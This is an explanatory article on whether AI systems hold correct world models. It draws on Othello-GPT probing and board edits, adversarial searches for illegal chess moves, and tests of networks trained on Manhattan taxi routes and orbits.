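# Whether machine-generated knowledge can be trusted without a verified model of the world

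## What it means for a machine to have a correct model of the world

In artificial intelligence (AI), a world model is a representation of the possible states of some part of the world and how those states change, which a system uses to predict events or choose actions. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943, before AI was a field, that an organism carries a small-scale model of reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting. AI systems now produce descriptions of the world in many forms, including the internal states of neural networks, databases, simulation programs and mathematical proofs, and anyone who relies on such a description has reason to care whether it is correct.

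If a navigation program's turn-by-turn directions nearly always get its users to their destinations, that is some evidence that the program holds a correct map of the city, but it does not prove it. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world* describes a network that gave near-perfect directions in New York without an accurate map of the city.

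### A town with four junctions

A town with four junctions is enough to define the terms. Two-way streets join the junctions in a ring: A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A. The state of this world is the junction where a car stands, and the car changes the state by driving along one street.

A knowledge representation is any structure, hidden or written out, that encodes claims about the world for a machine to use. A list of the four streets and a table of stored answers, with entries such as "from A to C, drive through B", are both knowledge representations. Only the list is also a world model, because it gives the positions a car can have and the moves between them.

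The street list is an explicit world model, one written in a form people can read, such as equations, logical statements or code. An implicit world model is one that nobody has written down. Suppose engineers train a neural network on thousands of trip logs without giving it the list. If the network has a map at all, researchers have to infer it from the network's behaviour or from its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

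What would count as finding one? Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a criterion. Let α be the process that turns a car's journey into a log, f₁ the network's calculation from the log to its activations, and g a simple function that reads a junction off the activations. Let φ be the function that looks at the town itself and names the junction where the car stands. The activations contain a model of the car's position if

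φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α,

which means that reading the network and looking at the town always give the same answer. In practice g is usually a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact out of the activations. It has to be simple, often no more than a weighted sum, since a complicated reader could work out the junction on its own and the network would get the credit.

Li and colleagues add the condition that no equally simple function can read the answer off the raw input. If the log lists the junctions by name, its last entry is the car's position, so finding that position in the activations shows nothing about the network. If the log lists only clockwise and anticlockwise moves, the position depends on the difference between the two counts and repeats every four steps round the ring. Once such a log has four or more moves, no weighted sum of its entries will identify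 the junction. If a weighted sum of the network's activations does identify it, the network has done some of the computation itself. The criterion covers only states, and Li and colleagues leave the modelling of actions to later work, so a network could satisfy the criterion and still lack a full world model in the sense used here.

Whether a model exists and whether it is right are separate matters, and the second has two parts. A model is sound if everything it says or permits is true or valid in the world it describes. It is complete if everything true or valid in that world can be obtained from it. For the town:

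| Streets in the model | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–D | yes | no, D–A is missing |
| A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A, A–C | no, A–C does not exist | yes |
| A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A | yes | yes |

A sound but incomplete model can still be useful. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026), a formal account of when an AI system may rely on a message, gives the example of a passport-renewal program that omits the rules for first applications. Whatever the program derives about renewals also follows from the full rules. The danger is in treating a claim as false because the model doesn't support it. If a list of streets leaves out the one joining D to A, a careless reader would wrongly conclude that no such street exists, even though every line of the list is true. Alglave and Cousot therefore distinguish four cases, in which a body of rules supports a claim, its negation, both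 or neither.

### Three standards of correctness

People can mean different things when they call a model correct. The weakest standard is accuracy on familiar inputs, which requires correct predictions only for the kinds of cases the system has already met. A stricter standard, accuracy under change, requires correct answers after someone has altered the world or about situations unlike the earlier ones. Structural correspondence is stricter still, and requires the parts of the model and the relations between them to match those of the world.

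Suppose a delivery firm has its depot at A, so every recorded trip starts there. A system trained on those trips ends up with an internal map of four streets: A–B, B–C, D–A and B–D. B–D does not exist, and the real street C–D is missing from the map.

| Request | Correct route | The system's route |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | A–B | A–B |
| A to C | A–B–C or A–D–C | A–B–C |
| A to D | A–D | A–D |
| A to C, with B–C closed | A–D–C | none |
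| A to D, with D–A closed | A–B–C–D | A–B–D |
| B to D | B–A–D or B–C–D | B–D |

The system is right on every delivery from the depot. A million more such deliveries would not correct either error, because none of them depends on C–D or B–D. The system fails if a street is closed or a delivery starts from B. It also fails structural correspondence, because it is neither sound nor complete.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell recalls a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those in its training set, but it had learned to treat a ruler as a sign of malignancy, because malignant lesions in that set were more likely to have a ruler beside them.

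Accuracy under change does not guarantee structural correspondence either, at least when the changes come from a fixed set. The town has 12 ordered pairs of start and destination and 2⁴ = 16 patterns of open and closed streets, so a table with 192 entries could hold the right answer to every request under every closure. No part of that table stands for the street C–D. If the town built a street from A to C, someone would have to add 192 entries to the table, but only one line to the street list. Li and colleagues similarly note that a program could predict every board position in noughts and crosses from a look-up table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say it had a model of the game. Wide success under change is still evidence of structure, especially when there are too many possible changes to tabulate easily. Forty streets allow about a trillion patterns of closure,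 and a system that coped with any of them on demand would be hard to explain as a table.

A model can correspond to the structure of the world without copying everything in it. *World Models*, a 2026 survey of the field, requires only that a model represent enough for useful prediction and control. A street map can omit the colour of the houses and still be correct. What a model must contain depends on the questions people use it to answer, and Mitchell describes a scale, due to the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that orders models by the questions they can answer. At the bottom is a look-up table. A chart of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

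A harder question is which level of description a model must get right. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) note that "world model" has no agreed definition and borrow a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a network of dominoes tests whether a number is prime. Given 641 dominoes as input, one particular domino never falls. A model that tracked every domino would predict this correctly and could trace the physical causes, but the explanation is that 641 is prime. One could add primality to the model as another state, but Gupta and Pruthi object that the notion of a world model becomes difficult to falsify if it can absorb any abstract concept on request. They use the example to dispute the claim that having a world model amounts to understanding. It also shows that a correct model can omit what a person most wants to know, although tracking the dominoes would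 be enough for prediction alone.

### True answers and justified reliance

A true answer is not necessarily knowledge that people can rely on. Suppose the depot's system receives no news of closures and sends a driver from A to C through B on a day when B–C happens to be open. The answer is true, but only by luck, because the system would have given the same one had the street been shut. Knowledge requires truth, as Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) stress in *Belief in the Machine* when they distinguish it from belief, but it also requires good grounds for the claim. Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021), in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*, prefer to speak of a system's "belief" for a related reason, which is that in general nobody can assume its models are correct or complete. Grounds can also become outdated. In Alglave and Cousot's main example,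 a program checks a draft passport application and records that it is ready, and the applicant then edits a required field. The recorded check is still true of the old draft, but it does not justify submitting the new one. Their method tests whether the evidence is current and whether the system has authority to act, but it takes the accepted facts and rules of the domain as given, so it would not catch a mistake in them.

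### Two opposed presumptions

Most users of an AI system cannot inspect its activations, so they start from a presumption about what is inside. Prominent researchers disagree about which presumption is reasonable for large language models. These are the networks behind chatbots, and they learn by predicting the next "token" (a word or word fragment) in a text.

Some experts presume that good prediction requires a model of the world. Quanta Magazine names Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah as experts who thought it obvious that these networks contain something like Craik's small-scale model. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton: "It's Far Too Late" to Stop Artificial Intelligence* that doing autocomplete properly requires understanding how the world works. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that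 the statistical regularities in text are produced by something in the world, including people with thoughts, feelings and ideas. A network that has to compress those regularities does best by capturing what produces them, he reasoned, and he concluded that a network that predicts the next token well has understood "the underlying reality" behind it.

How much the argument shows depends on how wide a range of cases "well" covers. The depot's system predicts perfectly from a wrong map because its trips never reach the places where the map is wrong. Hinton and Sutskever mean prediction over an enormous range of text, where a shortcut that works in one place should fail in another, which makes their case much stronger than a depot with three destinations. The argument is still only about what very good prediction would require, and one has to show that a given network predicts well enough, over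 a wide enough range, for it to apply. A reply on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), draws on ordinary experience. Its author reports that he spends much of his own time in research meetings doing glorified autocomplete.

The opposite presumption is that current systems hold large collections of rules of thumb. Quanta Magazine leans toward this view and uses the researchers' phrase "bags of heuristics" for disconnected rules that each handle some situations and may contradict one another. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues for it in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*. He defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of a set of entities. His examples are databases, the maps inside video games and the board that every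 conventional chess program updates after each move. He argues that nobody can point to where a language model stores all its information about a given person.

Marcus's evidence is mostly a catalogue of errors. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen may not jump over a knight, but it sometimes made that move in a game. Marcus infers that it had memorised common openings and the wording of the rules without forming a representation of the board. The errors do show that accuracy fails under change, since games go beyond memorised positions within a few moves. They are weaker evidence about structure, because a system might represent the board but use the representation badly. They also come from systems of 2025 and earlier, which newer ones have replaced.

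The disagreement is partly about what counts as a world model. Marcus wants distinct entities with properties, as in a physics engine, while Sutskever, as Mitchell quotes him, claims that networks have "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world, which need not look like a database. A network could have one without the other. Mitchell takes an intermediate position in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. She finds some evidence of world models in networks trained on narrow domains such as board games, but no strong evidence yet for abstract ones in large language models, and she suspects that people, too, use a mixture of models and heuristics. Neither presumption settles whether to trust a given answer. Sutskever told Patel in the same interview that if the technology disappointed economically, he would attribute it to poor reliability, with users still having to double-check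 everything.

To double-check an answer, people need to compare it with the world itself, compare it with a model they already trust, or ask a judge competent to say whether it is right. The relevant part of the world may be out of reach or still in the future, and there may be no trusted model of it. There may also be no competent judge, particularly if, as one argument holds, a checker must be more capable than the system it checks.

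## Board games: reading the board inside a network

Board games make it easy to compare a network with a trusted model, because a short program can hold the complete rules and work out every position exactly. Researchers train a network only on lists of moves and then look for an implicit world model. Most of this work uses Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves records where each disc was placed but not its current colour.

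### Training a probe

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT, with the same design as the GPT language models, to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and they trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board, not even the information that C4 is next to B4. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check that the network had not simply memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's most probable next move was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time.

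Accurate predictions don't show how the network makes them, so Li and colleagues trained classifiers, called probes, on its activations without changing the network. They fed in a partial game and copied the 512 activations that one of the network's eight layers produced for the latest move. An ordinary Othello program replayed the same moves and labelled every square black, white or empty. They then trained a probe to predict the labels from the activations, using 80 per cent of the examples, and counted its errors on the other 20 per cent.

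One type of probe was linear. For activations x it computes softmax(Wx), which is a weighted sum for each of the three labels, turned into probabilities. The other type had an extra layer, softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and it could combine activations in more complicated ways. Their lowest error rates in any layer were:

| Network under the probe | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
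|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Even random weights preserve some information about the moves, so the untrained network shows how much of the board a probe can recover when the network has learned nothing. The two-layer probe did hardly better than the linear one on the untrained network, so the probe's own power cannot explain the fall in its error to 1.7 per cent on the trained network.

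### Editing the board

A low error rate shows that the activations contain the board, but the network might make its predictions without using it. An intervention tests this. Suppose black is to move and a black disc, a white disc and an empty square are next to each other in a row, in that order. Black may play on the empty square. If the white disc were black, that line would no longer make the move legal. Li and colleagues made this kind of change in the activations, without altering the list of moves, and checked whether the predictions changed to match.

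To edit the board from B to B′, they held the probe fixed and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported B′:

x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures how far that reading is from the desired board, and α sets the step size. Editing a single layer is unlikely to work, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit and partly undo the change. The researchers therefore started at a middle layer and repeated the edit in each later layer.

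If the edited board allowed N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions from legal play, editing the activations reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. Over 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The impossible boards are the more convincing test because the network could not have taken the right answers from a stored game.

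### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes recovered the board state poorly, which remained puzzling because the network could evidently use it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the failure to the labels. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on their colour. Nanda and colleagues relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view and probed the same network again. A linear probe now reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", a linear probe had reached 75.0 per cent at best and a two-layer probe 98.7 per cent.

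A linear probe's success can depend on whether discs are labelled by colour or by whether they belong to the player about to move. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black. Black discs have the (m, t) pairs (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and white discs have (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). No weighted sum of m and t can put both black pairs above a threshold and both white pairs below it. If the activations contain m and t separately, a linear probe can therefore identify "mine" but not "black". A probe with an extra layer can identify "black" by combining the two signs.

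The better labels also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues took the direction in the activations that the probe associates with "mine" and added a multiple of it at every layer, with no step-by-step adjustment. Changing the owner of a disc in this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

The episode shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a representation. Anyone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board. Trying other labels was easy with Othello because everyone knows what the board contains. It is much harder when researchers want to find out what a system believes about something they don't understand themselves.

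Nanda and colleagues also found that the network does not rely only on the board to find legal moves. From about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. The researchers suspect that the network uses a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal late in the game. Yet editing the board in the second half of the game still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to combine several methods.

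The finding from Othello-GPT, a small network, doesn't depend on that network's design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board, and their internal features were very similar.

### Floors and headroom

A score of 99.6 per cent sounds conclusive, but a probe can earn much of such a score from what the move list gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score that a classifier can learn to reach from a stated set of simple facts about the input, without using the network at all. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers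 is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The floor depends on which facts count as simple. Garg tried three sets, each containing the one before, on 1,000 random games with the "mine" and "yours" labels:

| What the classifier uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 |
| Also whether either player used the square in the last four moves, and its distance from the last move | 0.66 |
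| Also whether anyone has ever played there, who, and how long ago | 0.81 |
| Linear probe on the network's activations | 0.99 |

The third set describes the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. This is the right comparison for a claim about a world model because it requires no understanding of how Othello works. The move list shows who filled each square, and a filled square never becomes empty again. The real board differs only where a disc has flipped, and finding those discs means applying the rules to the whole position at every move. By Garg's unrounded figures, the linear probe closes 92 per cent of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score.

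The same comparison gives a different result for the black and white labels. In Garg's replication, a linear probe for them scored 0.74, below the floor of 0.80 that one could reach by ignoring flips altogether, so its score is no evidence of a world model. The floor thus quantifies Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition about what an equally simple function can read from the raw input.

At least one well-known probing result fails the test. Earlier researchers had reported that the language model Llama-2 represents the locations of places in New York City. Garg explained 33 per cent of the variation in location from the spelling of the place names, while the published probes explained 22 per cent for a small version of the model and 36 per cent for a large one. The Othello result holds up much better, though a stronger classifier might raise the floor. The method also does not show whether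 the network uses what the probe finds, which still requires an intervention.

### From states to rules

Board probes cover only the states of the game, not how they change. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied how Othello-GPT gets from a board to a legal move. They tried to describe single neurons by short rules such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". Such rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one of the later layers well. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal, the network's probability for that square fell by an average of 0.057 in positions with that pattern, compared with 0.031 in positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. The probability seldom collapsed completely, so they conclude that the network has other mechanisms that they did not find.

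Some of the rules are only approximate. In an example that Singh and colleagues take from earlier work, a neuron responds if the latest move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. That is often right, but A4 might have been legal because of a diagonal, and then the row need not change. Othello-GPT seems to have both a nearly complete board and a bag of heuristics that maintains it and reads moves from it. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) calls this sort of competence "fractured understanding", meaning that it rests on many locally reliable fragments rather than a few general principles.

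If the rules are separate from the board, a network could keep one board and apply different rules to it. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested this by training single networks on two games at once. One variant of Othello flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. Another removes trapped discs and lets players move next to any of their own discs. The networks predicted moves almost perfectly in both games without building a separate board for each. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in the other game nearly as well as a probe trained on that game.

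In a third variant, Chawla and colleagues kept the rules of Othello but scrambled the names of the squares. The two internal boards had a similarity of 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. A single rotation of the activations raised the similarity to 0.98, while the same procedure applied to random directions gives 0.68. The board inside the network is therefore more abstract than the tokens it came from. The shared board also makes verification harder, because even someone who reads it perfectly cannot tell from it which game's rules the network will apply next. Chawla and colleagues located that choice in the middle layers and could switch it by editing the activations there.

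Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, sorted illegal moves into three classes (moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player) and added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all of them. The total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58, where sampling from the network's probabilities would produce an illegal move about one time in fourteen. The error rate of 0.01 per cent does not reflect this because it counts only the network's most probable move, which is almost always legal.

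Linear probes on the activations could distinguish legal from illegal moves, and the three classes from one another. Cao and colleagues also tried to detect violations without any labelled examples of illegal moves. They measured how far the activations shift from one move to the next, and compared the shifts before and after each move with those in legal games. Given one illegal and one legal move, this detector ranks the illegal one as more suspicious about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Applying it to features from a second network, trained to break the activations into simpler parts, raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Such a detector would be useful where nobody can write down the rules, but it misses too many violations to serve as a check on its own, and even here it needed legal games for calibration.

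### Looking for illegal moves in chess

All these tests use typical games or random positions. A network could pass them and still fail in positions that seldom come up. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, went looking for such failures in chess. They begin with a formal definition. Let W(s) be the set of legal next moves after a sequence of moves s, and let m(s) be the move that the network plays. The network is sound if

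m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s that has at least one legal continuation.

A single illegal reply in a single legal game disproves soundness, so Othello-GPT, with its error rate of 0.01 per cent, is not sound either. But the definition is lenient in that it considers only the move the network plays, which in the main experiments is the most probable one, and ignores any probability left on illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity do not require completeness, because theoretical results show that no learner can recover the rules of a language exactly from samples alone, even for quite simple languages, although learning to produce only valid sequences is possible in theory.

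The study trained 24 networks, one for each combination of six training sets and four training objectives. Three sets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million), and three contained games by strong players, chess engines or users of the website Lichess. The usual objective was to predict the next token of the game. A second was to assign equal probability to every legal move. The other two objectives were the same tasks with a linear board probe attached during training, so the network also had to make the position readable to the probe.

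On ordinary test games, the networks with the largest training sets chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time. Even these small error rates add up over a game. If errors were independent and occurred on 0.2 per cent of moves, a network that made 75 moves per game would break a rule in about one game in seven, without anyone trying to make it fail.

In the tests an adversary plays white against the network. It may make only legal moves, and it wins if the network replies with an illegal one. The most effective adversary is the illegal-move oracle. For each legal white move, it looks up the probabilities that the network would give to black's replies and notes the highest probability of any illegal reply. It then plays the move for which that number is largest. For the network trained on 10 million random games to predict the next token, the results over 1,000 openings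 were:

| How white chooses among its legal moves | Share of games with an illegal reply |
|---|---|
| The move the network itself finds most probable | 0.172 |
| The move the network finds least probable | 0.516 |
| The move that makes the probe's board most wrong | 0.541 |
| At random | 0.673 |
| Illegal-move oracle | 0.972 |

None of the 24 networks was sound. Networks trained on large collections of human or engine games at first looked much better, and the Lichess network gave an illegal reply to the oracle in just under 40 per cent of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the network's moves were leading games back to familiar positions, so they started it from random legal openings. After 60 random moves, it gave an illegal reply in 86.4 per cent of games. Many networks also became unreliable as soon as a game ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training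 data.

### Does the network use the board?

Balogh and Jelasity also report that in most of their networks, the board decoded by a probe plays no causal role in choosing the next move. One reason to think so is that, in the results above, an adversary that made the decoded board as wrong as possible did worse than one that moved at random. When the first adversary did succeed against that network, the illegal move was legal on the decoded board in only 14 per cent of cases, so a network relying on that board would have avoided the move in the rest. Attaching a board probe during training made little difference, with the oracle's success rate going from 0.972 to 0.976.

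They then compared two directions in the last layer's activations, the one that most changes the error in the decoded board and the one that most changes the error in the predicted move. The two directions were almost at right angles in every network, so a small change along one hardly affects the other's error.

This seems to contradict the Othello results, where editing the board reliably changed the moves, but part of the difference is probably due to which layers the researchers examined. The chess probes read only the last layer, after which a single weighted sum produces the next token. In Othello-GPT, the neurons that turn a board into legal moves are in earlier layers, and the edits worked because they began in the middle of the network or covered all of it. A chess network might use its board halfway through and carry a leftover copy to the last layer, where changing it would have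 no effect. The right angles in the last layer are compatible with this explanation.

The two groups also asked different questions. The Othello edits show that changing a network's internal board is enough to change its moves, while the chess attacks show that a wrong board is usually not the cause of wrong moves. Both could be true of the same network if it uses several shortcuts as well as a board, as Nanda and Singh and their colleagues suspect Othello-GPT does. An adversary searching for failures will tend to find positions where a shortcut overrides the board, while an average over typical positions will mostly reflect moves based on the board.

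Differences between the games may also matter. Legality in Othello depends on short patterns along a few lines, and 20 million random games cover them thoroughly. Chess has six kinds of piece, as well as pins, checks and castling rights that depend on earlier moves. It may be easier for a network to learn what usually follows a given sequence of moves than to compute legality from a position. None of these explanations has been established. Editing the middle layers of the chess networks would show whether the choice of layer is responsible, and playing the illegal-move oracle against Othello-GPT would show how much depends on having an adversary.

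Similar evidence from outside games suggests that a network can contain information its output does not reflect. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained versions of the language model Gemma 2 to write plans, such as plans for stacking blocks in a given order one at a time. Linear probes could tell valid from invalid next actions and read some but not all facts about the blocks. In some versions, the model's activations separated valid from invalid actions well, but the probabilities it gave to those actions separated them poorly.

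Emami and colleagues got the most accurate world models by training on random walks through the possible states, and less accurate ones by training on the best plans. The result for the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games is consistent with this. Its first choice was an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time, although it also had far fewer games to learn from. A record of good decisions contains little about options that are legal but bad, so a network trained on it has less evidence for distinguishing them from impossible ones.

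### What each method verifies

All three methods provide evidence from tests rather than proof. A successful probe, measured against a proper baseline, shows that the state of the game can be read from the activations. A successful intervention shows that the network's predictions depend on that state, at least for the positions and layers that the researchers edited. Neither shows that the network obeys the rules. An adversarial search tests this directly, and a single success shows that the network can break them. A failed search is weaker evidence, because a better adversary might have succeeded. For example, the Lichess network failed in about one game in ten when tested against random moves, but nearly four times as often against the oracle.

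Every one of these results also depended on a program that already contained the true rules. The program supplied the labels for the probes and the list of legal moves on each edited board. In chess, it determined which moves the adversary could make and which of the network's replies were illegal. Nobody has such a program for most of the subjects people ask language models about.

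## City streets and planetary orbits: accurate predictions from a wrong model

Outside games, researchers can still compare a network with the truth if the subject's structure is known, as it is for city streets and the motion of planets under gravity. Keyon Vafa of Harvard University and his colleagues trained several networks on routes through Manhattan and another on simulated orbits, and the predictions were nearly perfect in both cases. They then tested the networks using only their outputs, and most of the results did not fit a correct model of the city or of gravity.

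### Telling states apart by what can follow

A hypothetical street has five junctions in a row, numbered 1 to 5. A car starts at junction 1 and moves one junction to the right (R) or left (L) at each step, without driving off either end. This is a small finite automaton, a system with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

The histories RRL and R both leave the car at junction 2, so any series of moves that is possible after one is possible after the other. The history RR leaves the car at junction 3. Junctions 2 and 3 both allow a move in either direction, so the next move alone doesn't distinguish R from RR. The sequence LL does, because it is possible from junction 3 but not from junction 2.

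Under the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. One can therefore check whether a network tracks the state by looking at the continuations it allows, though this may require looking several moves ahead.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Connect-4 to show how misleading it can be to judge a model by its next move. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and play on until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is valid if its column has room. A program that contains no information about the board and picks each column with probability 1/7 still makes a valid next move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

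Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that got the valid next moves exactly right after every history would have recovered all the rules. But the Connect-4 program shows that a network can be almost perfect at identifying valid next moves and still be far from recovering the rules. In one of their examples, a continuation of four moves is enough to tell two boards apart, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are not.

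### Compression and distinction

Because networks give almost every token some probability, Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed only if the network gives each of its moves a probability above 1 per cent. They then calculate two kinds of score.

The sequence compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. The network passes if it allows the same continuations after both. For example, RRL and R both lead to junction 2. If the network allowed LL after RRL but not after R, it would fail, because it would be treating junction 2 as two different places.

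Sequence distinction uses two histories that lead to different states. Some continuations are valid from the first state but not from the second. Of these, the test considers only the minimal ones, which become invalid from the second state at their last move. Two shares make up the score:

- recall = the share of the true distinguishing continuations that the network allows after the first history but not after the second;
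- precision = the share of the continuations that distinguish the histories according to the network that really do distinguish the states.

If the first history is RR and the second is R, a network that allows LL after both misses a real difference between junctions 3 and 2, which lowers its recall. If it allows RL after RR but not after R, it adds a difference that does not exist, which lowers its precision.

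The Connect-4 program allows every continuation after every history. It would therefore pass every compression test, but its distinction recall is zero. A good score on one measure means little without a good score on the other.

### Routes through Manhattan

New York City publishes the pick-up and drop-off points of taxi rides. Vafa and colleagues turned these into routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They wrote each route as a sequence with a start and a destination, then a list of compass directions, then an end marker. The end marker is valid only at the destination, so which entries can come next always depends on where the car is.

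The researchers built three training sets: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and 91 million random walks. The networks used the design of GPT-2, an early language model, and had either 89 million or 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The researchers tested the networks on pairs of start and destination that were not in the training data. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. The older tests, valid next moves and a linear probe for the current intersection, also gave high scores. The new ones did not:

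| Training routes | Valid next move | Probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A compression score of 0.10 means that in about nine cases out of ten, the network allowed a continuation after one history but not after the other, even though both left the car at the same intersection with the same destination. The test samples only 30 continuations per comparison, so it misses some failures. It misses more when the continuations are short. The network trained on random walks scores 100 per cent on compression with single-move continuations, but 50 per cent with full ones.

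Part of the poor distinction recall probably comes from the training data. A network trained only on efficient routes should assign almost no probability to a legal but wasteful turn, and the test then counts that turn as one the network excludes. The absence of wasteful routes doesn't explain the compression score of the network trained on shortest routes, because the shortest route from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the car reached the intersection.

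The 1 per cent cut-off also affects the scores, especially for the network trained on random walks. With a cut-off of one in a million, its compression score rises to 0.99, but its distinction recall drops to 0.11 because it allows too much. With a cut-off of one in ten thousand, it scores 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on distinction recall. At that cut-off it is much closer to a perfect model of the city than it appears in the table, though still not perfect. The other two networks do badly at every cut-off.

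### Impossible streets and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. They sampled 6,400 routes between random intersections and wrote a program that followed them turn by turn, with every intersection in its real position. The program drew a real street if one matched the turn, and otherwise invented the street that let it follow the rest of the route for longest. They limited how long an invented street could be and how many streets could leave an intersection.

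The map for the network trained on random walks had streets that ran east although the routes labelled them north-west, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below. About one in five of the sampled routes was invalid, a much higher rate than before, because the routes ran between randomly chosen intersections and so differed from the trips in the taxi data. As a control, the researchers put random errors into the same share of correct routes. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors cannot explain the strange streets. A network can produce directions without containing any fixed map, so the drawing is best read as a summary of the network's errors.

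In the next test, the researchers forced detours. At each move there was a set probability that they would replace the network's choice with a random valid one, always leaving some way to reach the destination. The share of valid routes was:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
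| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The first two networks have the same weakness as the delivery system whose trips all began at the depot. Their training data never included a car off an efficient route, so a single forced turn could put them in a situation that was not in the data. The network trained on random walks coped even when half of all moves were detours, although its map also contained impossible streets. Its failures on the map and in the compression test would have been a poor guide to how it handled detours.

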